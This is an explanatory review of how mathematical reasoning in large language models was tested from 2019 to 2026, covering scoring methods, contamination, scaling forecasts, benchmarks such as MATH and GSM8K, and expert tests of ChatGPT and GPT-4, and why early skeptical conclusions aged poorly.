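# Early skeptical evaluations of mathematical reasoning in large language models, and why their conclusions aged

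## How mathematical ability in language models is tested

From 2019 to 2025, researchers who tested large language models on mathematics kept finding them weak, and many concluded that the models match patterns rather than reason. As late as February 2025, *Line Goes Up?* (2025) held that the models "lack robust reasoning capabilities" and that the newest kind offered no general solution. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026.

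How much the early findings conflict with the later proofs depends on what the tests measured and how people interpreted the scores.

### What a language model does

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token is, given some text. A token is a piece of text. A short common word is usually one token, a rare word is usually several, and a long number is often split into chunks of a few digits. To answer a question, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end. The pick usually involves chance, so two runs on the same question can produce different answers.

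A language model computes its output with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. Programmers do not write in the rules for fractions. In the first stage of training, the model practises predicting the next token in an enormous body of text, and a mistake is a poor prediction. Later stages adjust the same weights to make answers more useful. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards success and teaches them to write at length before they answer.

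In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed. The user supplies a prompt, which is the text that the model continues. It contains a question, often with instructions and sometimes with a few solved examples. The prompt may also ask for a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The network computes each token by sending the text through its layers once, and the number of layers is the same for 2 + 2 as for a page-long integral. Each written step becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a model that writes more steps does more computation before it answers.

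*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a single pass through a model should generally fail on tasks where the number of steps must grow with the length of the question. Most leading models are transformers, and an idealized transformer that is allowed to write t tokens can carry out any computation of t steps. A test that allows only an immediate answer therefore measures something different from one that leaves room for working.

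### Three ways to score an answer

A pupil can correctly simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by dividing top and bottom by 16. Striking out the 6 in both numbers also gives 1/4, but the method is invalid. Striking out the 3s in 13/39, for example, gives 1/9, when the answer is 1/3. A pupil who used this method would still get full marks on a test consisting of 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, because it happens to give the right answer for all four.

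A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Most early mathematical benchmarks were final-answer benchmarks, which check only the last number or expression and ignore the reasoning. A computer can easily score thousands of answers this way, but a correct answer reached by an invalid method still passes. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue that this kind of scoring is especially unsuited to mathematics, because mathematicians reject a result with a faulty derivation even when the number is right.

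Models differ greatly in how often valid proofs support their correct answers. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected solutions in which models reached the correct answers to competition problems, and had people check the arguments. When a valid proof was also required, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its final-answer accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%, although the two had scored about the same on answers alone. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, also found that models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Their checklist of flaws includes circular arguments, which assume what they should prove.

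Final-answer scoring can also mark correct answers wrong, because the answer key contains an error or because the scoring program fails to recognize 0.25 as 1/4. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scoring program at MathArena, an ETH Zurich platform that tests models on recent mathematics, became less reliable as the problems got harder. In August 2026 MathArena replaced the program with a language model that compares each submitted answer with the answer key. The language model's verdicts matched the true labels on 99.65% of earlier responses.

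In a proof-based evaluation someone grades the whole written argument, and the struck-out digits lose their marks. This takes skilled labour. *The Open Proof Corpus* needed 13 judges, mostly people with olympiad-level experience, and four weeks to grade 5,062 proofs. The judges were not infallible either. Two of them graded about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4%. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

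(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p of about 5%, which is tolerable for comparing models but less so for deciding whether one particular hard proof is correct. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error in the proof.

Language models can also grade proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of proofs, close to the rate at which human graders agree with each other. But when Dekoninck and colleagues tested four models on grading their own proofs, three were less accurate than on proofs they hadn't written. MathArena avoids part of the difficulty by asking models to prove statements that are known to be false. Any claimed proof must then be wrong, so graders don't have to find the mistake.

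In formal testing, the model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean users may cite any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in mathlib, a shared library. No theorem there allows striking out digits, and nobody can add one, because it would be false.

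The formal statement can still be wrong. If someone writing in Lean forgets to specify that 13/39 is a fraction, Lean treats the numbers as whole numbers and discards remainders. Both 13/39 and 1/9 then equal 0, so Lean accepts the "theorem" that they are equal. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem with a similar mistake. It allows all the numbers except the exponent to be zero, which makes the statement trivially false. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code, the post finds about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

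The checking program may also contain bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in such bugs in 2026, when AI models had become good at finding them, and recommends running several independent checkers on the same proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports doing this for the Riemann hypothesis and comparing the proved statement with the one experts had vetted in mathlib.

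Lean tests have another drawback as a measure of mathematical ability, because writing Lean is a separate skill. In 2025 the best specialized Lean model that Dekoninck and colleagues considered solved under 19% of a collection of university competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in ordinary language, solved almost 83% of the sample they graded. The gap persists in newer models. In MathArena's September 2026 editions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 91.5% of the final-answer questions and 35.8% of the Lean questions. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored lower on final answers, at 82.1%, but higher in Lean, at 47.2%. The two sets contain different problems, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much formalization lowers scores. Still, the Lean scores alone are a poor guide to either model's mathematical knowledge.

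### Repeated attempts, contamination and saturation

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right, usually with one attempt at each. Because a model's answer to the same question can vary between attempts, researchers also report pass@k, the share of questions that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Two models with the same accuracy can have different pass@k scores. Suppose both have an accuracy of 40%. If one has a 40% chance of solving each question on every independent attempt, its pass@8 is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%. If the other always solves the same 40% of the questions and never solves the rest, its pass@8 is still 40%.

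A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Dekoninck and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write eight proofs per problem and choose one. Accuracy rose from 26% to 36% when the model simply graded the proofs, and to 47% when it compared them in pairs, as in a tournament.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated score may reflect recall of those questions, and researchers later developed several ways to detect contamination. Nwadike and colleagues also worry about a milder problem, where the model has practised on other questions of the same type. They suggest that after three such questions the fourth may still take some reasoning, but after ten thousand the next may take only something like muscle memory. It is not obvious that this should count against the model, since pupils prepare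 for exams in the same way. MathArena limits contamination by drawing new questions from recent papers and retiring old ones.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. On MATH 500, a popular set of competition problems, Arkoudas and Batzoglou list scores of 87.6% for GPT-4.1, 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 91.5% for DeepSeek 3.1. On one of their own proof-writing tasks, the same models differed much more, scoring 35%, 94% and 49%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou would retire a test only when most models score above 90%, and see no harm in a few leading models doing so while the test still separates the rest.

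Scores can also understate what a model can do because of the prompt, the token limit, the tools or the scoring, a problem called under-elicitation. The MathArena team found that even connection failures with a model's provider could shift results, and it now investigates any discrepancy with the provider's own figures before publishing.

### Performance, mechanism and limit

Skeptical papers make three kinds of claim, often in the same paragraph. A performance claim reports a model's score on a particular test at a particular date. A typical example, from *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), is that several leading models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored no more than 20% on its proof problems, while two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nearly 60%. A mechanism claim describes how a model gets its answers, for example by matching patterns. A limit claim states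 that language models as a class cannot do something. *Line Goes Up?* makes a mechanism claim when it attributes good scores to statistical associations and heuristics, and comes close to a limit claim when it extends that conclusion to reasoning models in general.

Inferring how a model solves problems from its test score raises a problem of construct validity, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. The word "reasoning" makes this worse because, as *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) points out, readers interpret it based on what they know of people and assume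 that related abilities come with it. Even *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which argues from tasks in invented languages that models do form abstractions from meaning, warns that many benchmarks fail to show that success requires the ability they are named after.

Later papers often cite a result about particular models as evidence of a limit on language models in general. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) traces an example from research on reading comprehension. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that small automatic additions to a text fooled the best systems of the day but did not fool people. The strongest of those systems scored 39 out of 100 on the harder altered test. A 2019 model scored 69, but papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems in general. The delay before models are studied adds to the confusion. In ten analysis papers that Bowman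 sampled from a 2021 conference, the median gap between a model's release and the study of its weaknesses was nearly three years.

A hypothetical result shows how much evidence each kind of claim needs. Suppose a model scores 40% in March 2024 on a benchmark of 100 school problems that grades only the final answers.

To support the performance claim, the researcher has to report the model version, the prompt, the tools, the token limit and the number of attempts, and ought to read the 60 failures. If 5 of them gave the right answer in a form that the scoring program could not parse, and another 15 were cut off at the token limit, the model solved at least 45 of the 100 problems and might have solved as many as 60. If the problems are a sample from a larger pool, chance adds a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

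A score of 40% on 100 questions is no evidence that a model recalls familiar problems instead of working them out, because a model that reasons well but makes slips could score the same. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a test on which they predict different results, such as a perturbed benchmark, which changes the names, numbers or wording of existing questions. If the model still solves 38 of the 40 questions it got right, recall is a poor explanation, but if it solves only 12, recall looks likely. Researchers should also check that the new numbers don't make the questions harder, and rerun the original questions, because a model that answers partly by chance will miss some it previously got right even when nothing has changed. Reading the model's chain of thought helps only to the extent that the written steps produced the answer.

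To claim that language models cannot do school mathematics, a researcher needs evidence that also covers models nobody has built yet. A theorem could provide it if its assumptions hold for models as people use them. For example, a result about a single pass through the network does not cover a model that writes out its working. Without a theorem, the researcher would want to see the failure persist across larger models, longer answers, better prompts and new training methods, which a test of one model at one point in time cannot show.

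If a later model scores 95% on fresh problems of the same kind, the claim about a limit is false. The 40% is still a correct record of the 2024 model, and any sound finding about how that model got its answers also still holds. Critics may suspect that contamination explains the later score, but they cannot make that objection to the first proof of an open conjecture, because the training data could not have contained the proof.

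## Word problems and forecasts of slow progress, 2019 to 2022

### School exercises and short stories

Some of the evidence people later cited against language models came from much smaller neural networks. In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) trained networks at the AI company DeepMind only on school mathematics. They wrote a program that generates questions in algebra, arithmetic, probability and other topics, based on a school curriculum for pupils up to 16. They trained each network on two million questions of each type, then tested it on new questions of the same types and on harder versions, such as those with larger numbers or longer sums. An answer counted as correct only if every character matched the expected answer.

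The best network was a transformer with 30 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It scored 76% on the familiar kinds of question and 50% on the harder versions. It got 14 of 40 questions right from British exams for 16-year-olds, which is about an E grade.

Saxton and colleagues also tried to work out how the networks got their answers. The transformer scored 90% or more on questions that used only addition and subtraction, or only multiplication and division, but about 50% on questions that mixed all four operations with brackets. A network can process a plain sum in parallel, but brackets force it to calculate intermediate values first. Saxton and colleagues took the gap as evidence that the networks had learned "relatively shallow tricks" and no real procedure for algebra. Some odd errors also suggested this. The networks could add six 1s, but they still answered 6 when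 given seven. One transformer gave 68 for "Calculate 17 * 4." and 69 for the same question without the full stop.

The evidence for this claim about mechanism is fairly strong, but it concerns small networks that had to answer almost immediately. Even in this study, one network of an older design improved when given up to 16 extra steps of computation before answering. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, mention that Henighan and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that large transformers solve the vast majority of the test's exercises, apart from those with astronomically large numbers.

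*Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal, 2021) tested programs built specifically to turn a word problem into an expression such as 8 − 3, using problems for the first four school grades. The best program scored 88.7% on MAWPS and 82.2% on ASDiv-A, two standard collections of such problems. Patel and colleagues then deleted the question from every test problem, leaving, for example, only the information that Jack had 8 pens, Mary had 5, and Jack gave 3 to Mary. The best scores were still 77.7% on MAWPS and 64.4% on ASDiv-A.

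This result is less damning than it sounds, because a person who had to guess the missing question would probably guess how many pens Jack has left, and would often be right. When the questions were included, the best program also solved 63.3% of the ASDiv-A problems it had missed without them, so it was not ignoring the questions altogether. A second experiment shows more clearly how bad the collections were. Patel and colleagues built a network that received no information about word order, and it scored 77.9% on MAWPS. The network often relied on a single word. It multiplied when a story said that John delivered 3 letters at *every* house, even when the story gave a total of 24 letters and asked for the number of houses, so it answered 72 instead of 8.

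Patel and colleagues therefore wrote SVAMP, a benchmark of 1,000 problems made from 100 existing ones by changing the question, adding or altering information, or reordering the story. The best program's accuracy dropped to 43.8%. They concluded that existing programs could not robustly solve even elementary word problems, but added that not every program necessarily relied on single words as theirs had. None of the programs was a large language model, though the better ones used word representations from a smaller language model. Patel and colleagues also proposed that any future method that made a genuine advance should do well on SVAMP even if it had trained on other collections.

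### MATH and GSM8K

Hendrycks and colleagues did test language models, and on much harder questions. Their benchmark, MATH, contains 12,500 problems from American school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Only the final answer is scored, although every problem comes with a full solution that models can learn from.

The models scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. The best score came from the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, after extra training on exercises and on MATH's own training problems. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 5.2%. Six university students each spent an hour on 20 of the problems without a calculator. Their scores ranged from 40%, for a student who disliked mathematics, to 90%, for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. With so few people and problems, these scores are only a rough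 guide to human performance.

The test setup probably hid some of GPT-3's ability. The prompt contained eight sample problems with final answers but no working, and the model could write at most 20 tokens. But Hendrycks and colleagues had reason to think that working would not help, because GPT-2's score dropped from 6.9% to 5.3% when it wrote out a solution before answering. They suspected that an early mistake derailed the rest of the solution. A smaller GPT-2 got only about 40% right even when it was given the complete solution except for the final answer.

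Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, chose easier questions so that progress would be easier to measure. GSM8K, which they built at OpenAI, has about 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They thought a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them, and estimated that fewer than 2% contained serious errors. Writing out the steps did help on these problems. After fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular kind of material, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6% if it had learned to write out its steps, compared with 5.2% if it had learned to give only the answer.

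Their main proposal was a verifier, a second model that estimates whether a solution is correct. They first fine-tuned a model on the training problems and had it write 100 solutions to each. They labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained the verifier to predict the label. On the test, the first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the verifier picked the one it rated highest. With a verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Beyond about 400 solutions per problem, accuracy started to fall, apparently because a large enough set included wrong solutions that the verifier rated too highly.

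### Ten to the thirty-fifth parameters

Both papers estimated how large a model would have to be to do well without any change of method. They assumed a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in the number of parameters N adds the same number of percentage points:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀ N

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that 40% on MATH would take about 10³⁵ parameters. The scores of their smallest and largest GPT-2 models are enough to reproduce this estimate. The smallest, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%, and the largest, with 15 times as many, scored 6.9%. A 15-fold increase is 1.18 tenfold increases, so accuracy rose about 1.3 percentage points per tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the remaining 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases, from about 10⁹ parameters to 10³⁵.

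The whole estimate thus rests on a difference of 1.5 percentage points. With 5,000 test problems, chance alone gives that difference a margin of error of about 0.9 points, which would put the estimated model size anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10⁷⁹ parameters. The exact exponent means very little, but every number in that range is far too large to be practical, so the conclusion about size still holds as long as the method stays the same.

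Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a fine-tuned model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, over 50,000 times as many as GPT-3, to score 80% on GSM8K. They said they were extrapolating "naively".

Each paper also contained evidence that the method could be improved. Adding the verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that their smallest GPT-2, after training on a large collection of exercises, did about as well on MATH as a GPT-3 model 130 times larger that had not trained on the collection.

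### The forecasting contest

Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped build MATH, paid for an independent set of predictions in 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prize money by predicting the best MATH score each June from 2022 to 2025. They predicted 12.7% for 30 June 2022 and about 52% for June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high.

The best score on the MATH benchmark on 30 June 2022 was 50.3%. Steinhardt's talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022) described progress as much faster than predicted. The forecasters had predicted too low a score and had also been overconfident, since the result was far out in the tail of their distribution.

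The timing makes the forecast look slightly worse than it was. The 50.3% came from Google's model Minerva, which appeared on the day the forecast fell due. The best published score before it was still 6.9%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have been too optimistic. They had expected steady growth, but a year passed with no published progress before the jump.

Other forecasters missed the jump too. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that in a separate tournament in mid-2022, people with strong forecasting records at first gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%. They had not taken Minerva into account. By June 2023, the best score was already 69.6%. Steinhardt's own forecast for that month, made shortly after Minerva appeared, was slightly too high.

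### What beat the forecast

The first of the three changes Minerva combined was chain-of-thought prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved examples in the prompt and wrote out the reasoning in each. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model gave the answer 27 when the examples contained only answers, but when they included reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

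The change more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, outscored the fine-tuned GPT-3 with its verifier, without any training on the benchmark. Wei and colleagues found that the gain appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than they had without them. This probably explains much of why written steps had hurt GPT-2 on MATH, since that model had only 1.5 billion parameters. At least on hard problems, the failure was specific to small models and did not apply to language models in general.

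Wei and colleagues also tested why the steps helped. To check whether the extra computation involved in writing more was enough, they had the models write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and scores were about the same as without the steps. Reasoning that came after the answer didn't help either. They also read 50 solutions in which LaMDA, another Google model, had reached the right answer, and found sound reasoning in 48. Of 50 wrong solutions, just under half were nearly right, with an arithmetic error or one missing step. These results count against the idea that the models mostly reached correct answers by luck, though Wei and colleagues left open what computation produces an answer.

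The second change was majority voting. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposes sampling many chains of thought for the same question and taking the most common final answer. This works because different mistakes seldom lead to the same number. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 30% of its attempts and no particular wrong answer in more than 10%. A single attempt will probably fail, but in a vote over 64 attempts the right answer nearly always wins. If one wrong answer turns up 35% of the time, though, voting usually picks it. Unlike pass@k, voting does not require knowing which attempt was right. On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

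The third change was the training text. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, made Minerva by training PaLM further on a collection with 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Ordinary processing of web pages tends to damage formulas, so they took care to keep the formulas intact. They did not fine-tune Minerva on MATH. Minerva had no calculator, and its prompt contained four problems with worked solutions.

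### Refitting the line

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested PaLM and Minerva at the same three sizes, so their scores show how changing the method affects an extrapolation. The last column below shows where a straight line fitted to each row reaches 80%.

| Score on MATH | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion | Parameters needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% | about 10²⁹ |
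| Minerva, one answer | 14.1% | 27.6% | 33.6% | about 10¹⁶ |
| Minerva, majority vote | 25.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% | about 6 × 10¹³ |

For PaLM, the best-fitting line is roughly

accuracy = 4.1 × log₁₀ N − 39

in percentage points. Setting the accuracy to 80 gives log₁₀ N = 119/4.1, or about 29. A forecaster who had only the first row would have said that 80% on MATH needs a model more than 10¹⁷ times larger than the largest PaLM, and would have been right to call that impossible.

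Further training on technical text raises the line and steepens it to about 11 points for each tenfold increase in model size. This reduces the required size by a factor of more than 10¹³, and voting reduces it further, to about 100 times the size of the largest model. The models in the table stay the same size throughout. The smallest Minerva, answering once, beats the largest PaLM, which has about 60 times as many parameters.

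None of the three lines is very reliable. Each has only three points, and the largest Minerva model got much less of the extra training than the smaller ones, which flattens the two lower lines. A straight line also can't be right over a wide range. The one for PaLM predicts negative accuracy for models below about 4 billion parameters. More importantly, even a fit to perfect data would contain no information about the next change of method.

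*TinyGSM* (2023) reports 81.5% on GSM8K with a model of 1.3 billion parameters. Cobbe and colleagues had extrapolated that reaching 80% would take 10¹⁶ parameters, nearly eight million times as many. The TinyGSM researchers had a larger model, GPT-3.5-turbo, write practice problems in the style of GSM8K with solutions in Python code. Fine-tuning the small model on these problems raised its score from 44.6% to 68.2%. Adding a verifier, a method Cobbe and colleagues had recommended in the same paper as their extrapolation, raised it to 81.5%.

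### What the papers claimed

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that adding parameters would be impractical "if scaling trends continue", and that progress would probably need new algorithms. This has held up rather well. PaLM had more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and still got only 8.8% on MATH. Of the methods that followed, chain-of-thought prompting and voting arguably count as the new algorithms Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind, but training Minerva, an ordinary transformer, on technical text is harder to describe that way. They gave no date for the advances they called for, and the trend broke in little more than a year.

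Cobbe and colleagues also made their forecast conditional. They wrote that MATH would require an exorbitant number of parameters if researchers relied purely on generating solutions and current trends continued, and they offered this as a reason to look for better methods. Elsewhere they wrote, less cautiously, that models which write one token after another "have no mechanism to correct their own errors". That described the models of 2021 well enough, but it was wrong as a claim about what such models could ever do, because later reasoning models, which also write one token after another, learned to go back over their work.

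People who cited these papers often repeated the weaknesses they reported without mentioning the conditions under which they were found. Wei and colleagues cite both MATH and SVAMP for the statement that language models often struggle with arithmetic reasoning, although the SVAMP result concerned small specialized programs. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) still write that language models "continue to exhibit brittle generalization" and inconsistent arithmetic, and cite two papers from 2022. One of them is the Minerva paper, whose main result was the jump to 50.3%. Bowman had described the same pattern in research on reading comprehension.

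### When the benchmarks fell

Benchmark scores show approximately when models solved each test. Models had largely solved the generated school exercises by 2020. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that PaLM beat the best previous result on SVAMP without a chain of thought, and did better still with one. PaLM had not been trained specially on word problems, so this comes close to the sign of genuine progress that Patel and colleagues had asked for.

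Scores on GSM8K passed 80% in 2022. Steinhardt credits Huang and colleagues, who raised the score from 74% to 82% by training a model on step-by-step solutions. GSM8K remained in wide use until contamination and reworded versions of its questions made high scores harder to interpret.

Models took longer to reach high scores on MATH. In late 2021, Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus how high the score would be by 2025. A version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% in August 2023, but forecasters did not count it because their rules allowed no calculator. A model that can run code can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand possibilities. The best score that counted was 94.8% on 1 January 2025. The gold medallist had scored 90% in 2021, missing two problems because of arithmetic slips.

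## Expert tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Both did well on professional exams. To find out how far this ability extended, several mathematicians and computer scientists wrote or chose their own questions and read the full answers, not just the final results.

### Three sets of questions

Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, tested two January 2023 versions of ChatGPT on 709 prompts. Their collection, GHOSTS, includes exercises from graduate textbooks, proofs with gaps to fill, olympiad problems, integrals, problems from the MATH dataset, and requests to state or name definitions and theorems.

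The researchers rated every answer themselves. An answer got 1 if it did not address the question, 2 if it was on topic but entirely wrong, 3 if it was partly right, 4 if it was mostly right and 5 if it was completely right. For example, the prime divisors of 222 are 2, 3 and 37, so an answer of only 3 and 37 would get a 4. The pass mark was 3.5, halfway between 2 and 5.

The first version of ChatGPT averaged 3.20. It did best at naming a mathematical object from its description, averaging 4.30, and averaged only 2.51 on integrals. On the olympiad problems, three quarters of its answers got a 2 and none got a 5. GPT-4 averaged 4.15 on a subset of 170 prompts, and failed only the olympiad problems and one chapter of a graduate textbook. But the subset had just ten prompts from each source, so GPT-4's average of 3.50 on the integrals, which Frieder and colleagues called barely a pass, has a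 margin of error of about one point either way.

ChatGPT fully solved 29% of the sampled MATH problems, and Frieder and colleagues compared this unfavourably with Minerva's 50%. But Minerva reached 50% only with majority voting, and scored 33.6% when it gave one answer per problem, as ChatGPT did. GPT-4 fully solved 70% of a smaller sample.

Most answers had only one rater, and at least one error seems to have gone unnoticed. In one of the three answers that the paper prints as the best for one group of tasks, ChatGPT finds 8 solutions to cos(x/4) = cos x between 0 and 24π. The correct count is 20, because the solutions in that range are the 14 multiples of 8π/5 and the 8 multiples of 8π/3, and two numbers are on both lists.

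Davis and Aaronson (2023), in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, gave GPT-4 two plug-ins, which let it send requests to other programs. Wolfram Alpha does calculations and looks up facts, and Code Interpreter runs Python code that the model writes. Davis wrote 32 awkward calculations, such as the angle between Sirius and the Sun seen from Vega, and 53 questions that need no calculation, such as what an astronaut on the Moon would see during an eclipse. Aaronson wrote 20 problems that he and Davis considered more natural, such as the probability that a random 100-by-100 matrix of 0s and 1s is invertible in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

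GPT-4 scored about 53 out of 105 points with Wolfram Alpha and 58 with Code Interpreter. Davis and Aaronson guessed that this was the level of a middling undergraduate. They had written one more question but deleted it when they discovered that its answer is an open problem.

In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) tested GPT-4 on 21 short problems in arithmetic, counting, logic, scheduling and other areas. He made up most of them and altered the rest so that GPT-4 would be less likely to recognize them. He read its explanations, pointed out mistakes and asked it to try again, but GPT-4 solved none of the 21 problems.

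### How the models failed

Some failures were calculation errors. When Arkoudas asked GPT-4 to pick two numbers and multiply them, it wrote that 1405 × 1421 = 1,996,025, but the correct product is 1,996,505. ChatGPT integrated x²/2 and got x³/3 instead of x³/6. Frieder and colleagues noticed that such mistakes did not seem to depend on how complicated the algebra was. ChatGPT sometimes handled long expressions easily but failed to rearrange a simple one.

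False proofs were harder to spot. Arkoudas asked GPT-4 to prove or disprove that two statements are equivalent. The first is that properties P and Q apply to exactly the same things. The second is that P applies to everything if and only if Q does. They are not equivalent, because if P means "even" and Q means "odd", the second statement is true of the whole numbers (neither property applies to all of them) but the first is false. GPT-4 wrote an orderly proof of the equivalence, which assumed that if P holds for an arbitrary x, it holds for everything. When Arkoudas questioned this step, GPT-4 withdrew it but used the same fallacy in its next proof.

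ChatGPT almost never expressed doubt, even when it was completely wrong. When Frieder and colleagues asked for a function that is continuous at exactly one point, it offered one that is continuous everywhere except at that point. Much stronger models still sometimes claim to have proved something when they have not.

GPT-4 also had trouble going back to correct an early mistake. Arkoudas gave it a set of eleven even numbers and asked how many subsets add up to 37. There are none, because even numbers never add up to an odd one. GPT-4 wrote a correct program to count the subsets, which would have printed 0, but stated without running it that the output was 4. Asked to list the four subsets, it included numbers that were not in the set. After several corrections it listed three subsets that used only numbers from the set, but they added up to 36, 36 and 38. It never reconsidered whether such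 a subset could exist.

A tool like Code Interpreter would help with that problem, but GPT-4 often used its tools badly. In one of Davis and Aaronson's sorting questions, it called Wolfram Alpha 40 times and failed to get the date of the Hundred Years' War, which it could give without a plug-in. On a compound interest problem, the version with Code Interpreter worked through the years in text instead of running code, and got the answer wrong. Arkoudas argued that tools could not make up for weak reasoning, because deciding what to ask a tool requires reasoning. The 40 failed calls give his argument some support. Davis and Aaronson were still confident that either plug-in made GPT-4 much stronger, although they had run few tests without one.

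In other cases the answer contradicted the working. Arkoudas described a stack of five blocks, in which the second from the top is green and the fourth is not, and asked whether some green block must sit directly on one that is not green. The correct answer is yes, because if the third block is green, it sits on the fourth, and if it is not, the second sits on it. GPT-4 answered that there was not enough information. As a counterexample, it gave a stack whose third block was green and whose fourth was not.

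### From wrong answers to "can't reason"

Frieder and colleagues dated the versions they tested and concluded that both ChatGPT and GPT-4 performed well below the level of a graduate student. Davis and Aaronson were even more careful, calling their absolute scores meaningless because the choice of problems was arbitrary. They wrote that even if one system got a perfect score and the other failed completely, this would not show that only the first understands the subject.

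Arkoudas went much further, calling GPT-4 "utterly incapable of reasoning". He granted that people who can reason also make mistakes, but argued that GPT-4's were of a different kind. He thought a person who kept making them under questioning would have to lack basic concepts such as set membership. If that person also solved hard problems, he would suspect memorization or cheating.

That is a sensible way to judge a person, because someone who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always do the simple parts too. Davis and Aaronson found that this was not true of GPT-4. It solved the matrix problem, which they thought even strong students would find challenging, but failed most of the eclipse questions, which they thought middling high school students should find easy. Its solution to a radioactive decay problem included a consideration that Davis had overlooked. The failures Arkoudas recorded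 are good evidence that GPT-4 could not be trusted with a proof, but they don't show that it got its correct answers elsewhere without reasoning.

The choice of problems also matters. Davis and Aaronson wrote all their questions before they had any experience of GPT-4 with plug-ins, so they could not have picked ones they knew it would fail. Arkoudas reused at least one problem, on scheduling, from a broad evaluation of ChatGPT he had written in January, and noted that GPT-4 still got it wrong. GPT-4 scored 0 out of 21 on his problems, even though he credited it with flashes of brilliance, which suggests that the set was more a collection of failures than a fair sample of simple problems. Such a collection can show exactly where the model's reasoning goes wrong, but not how often.

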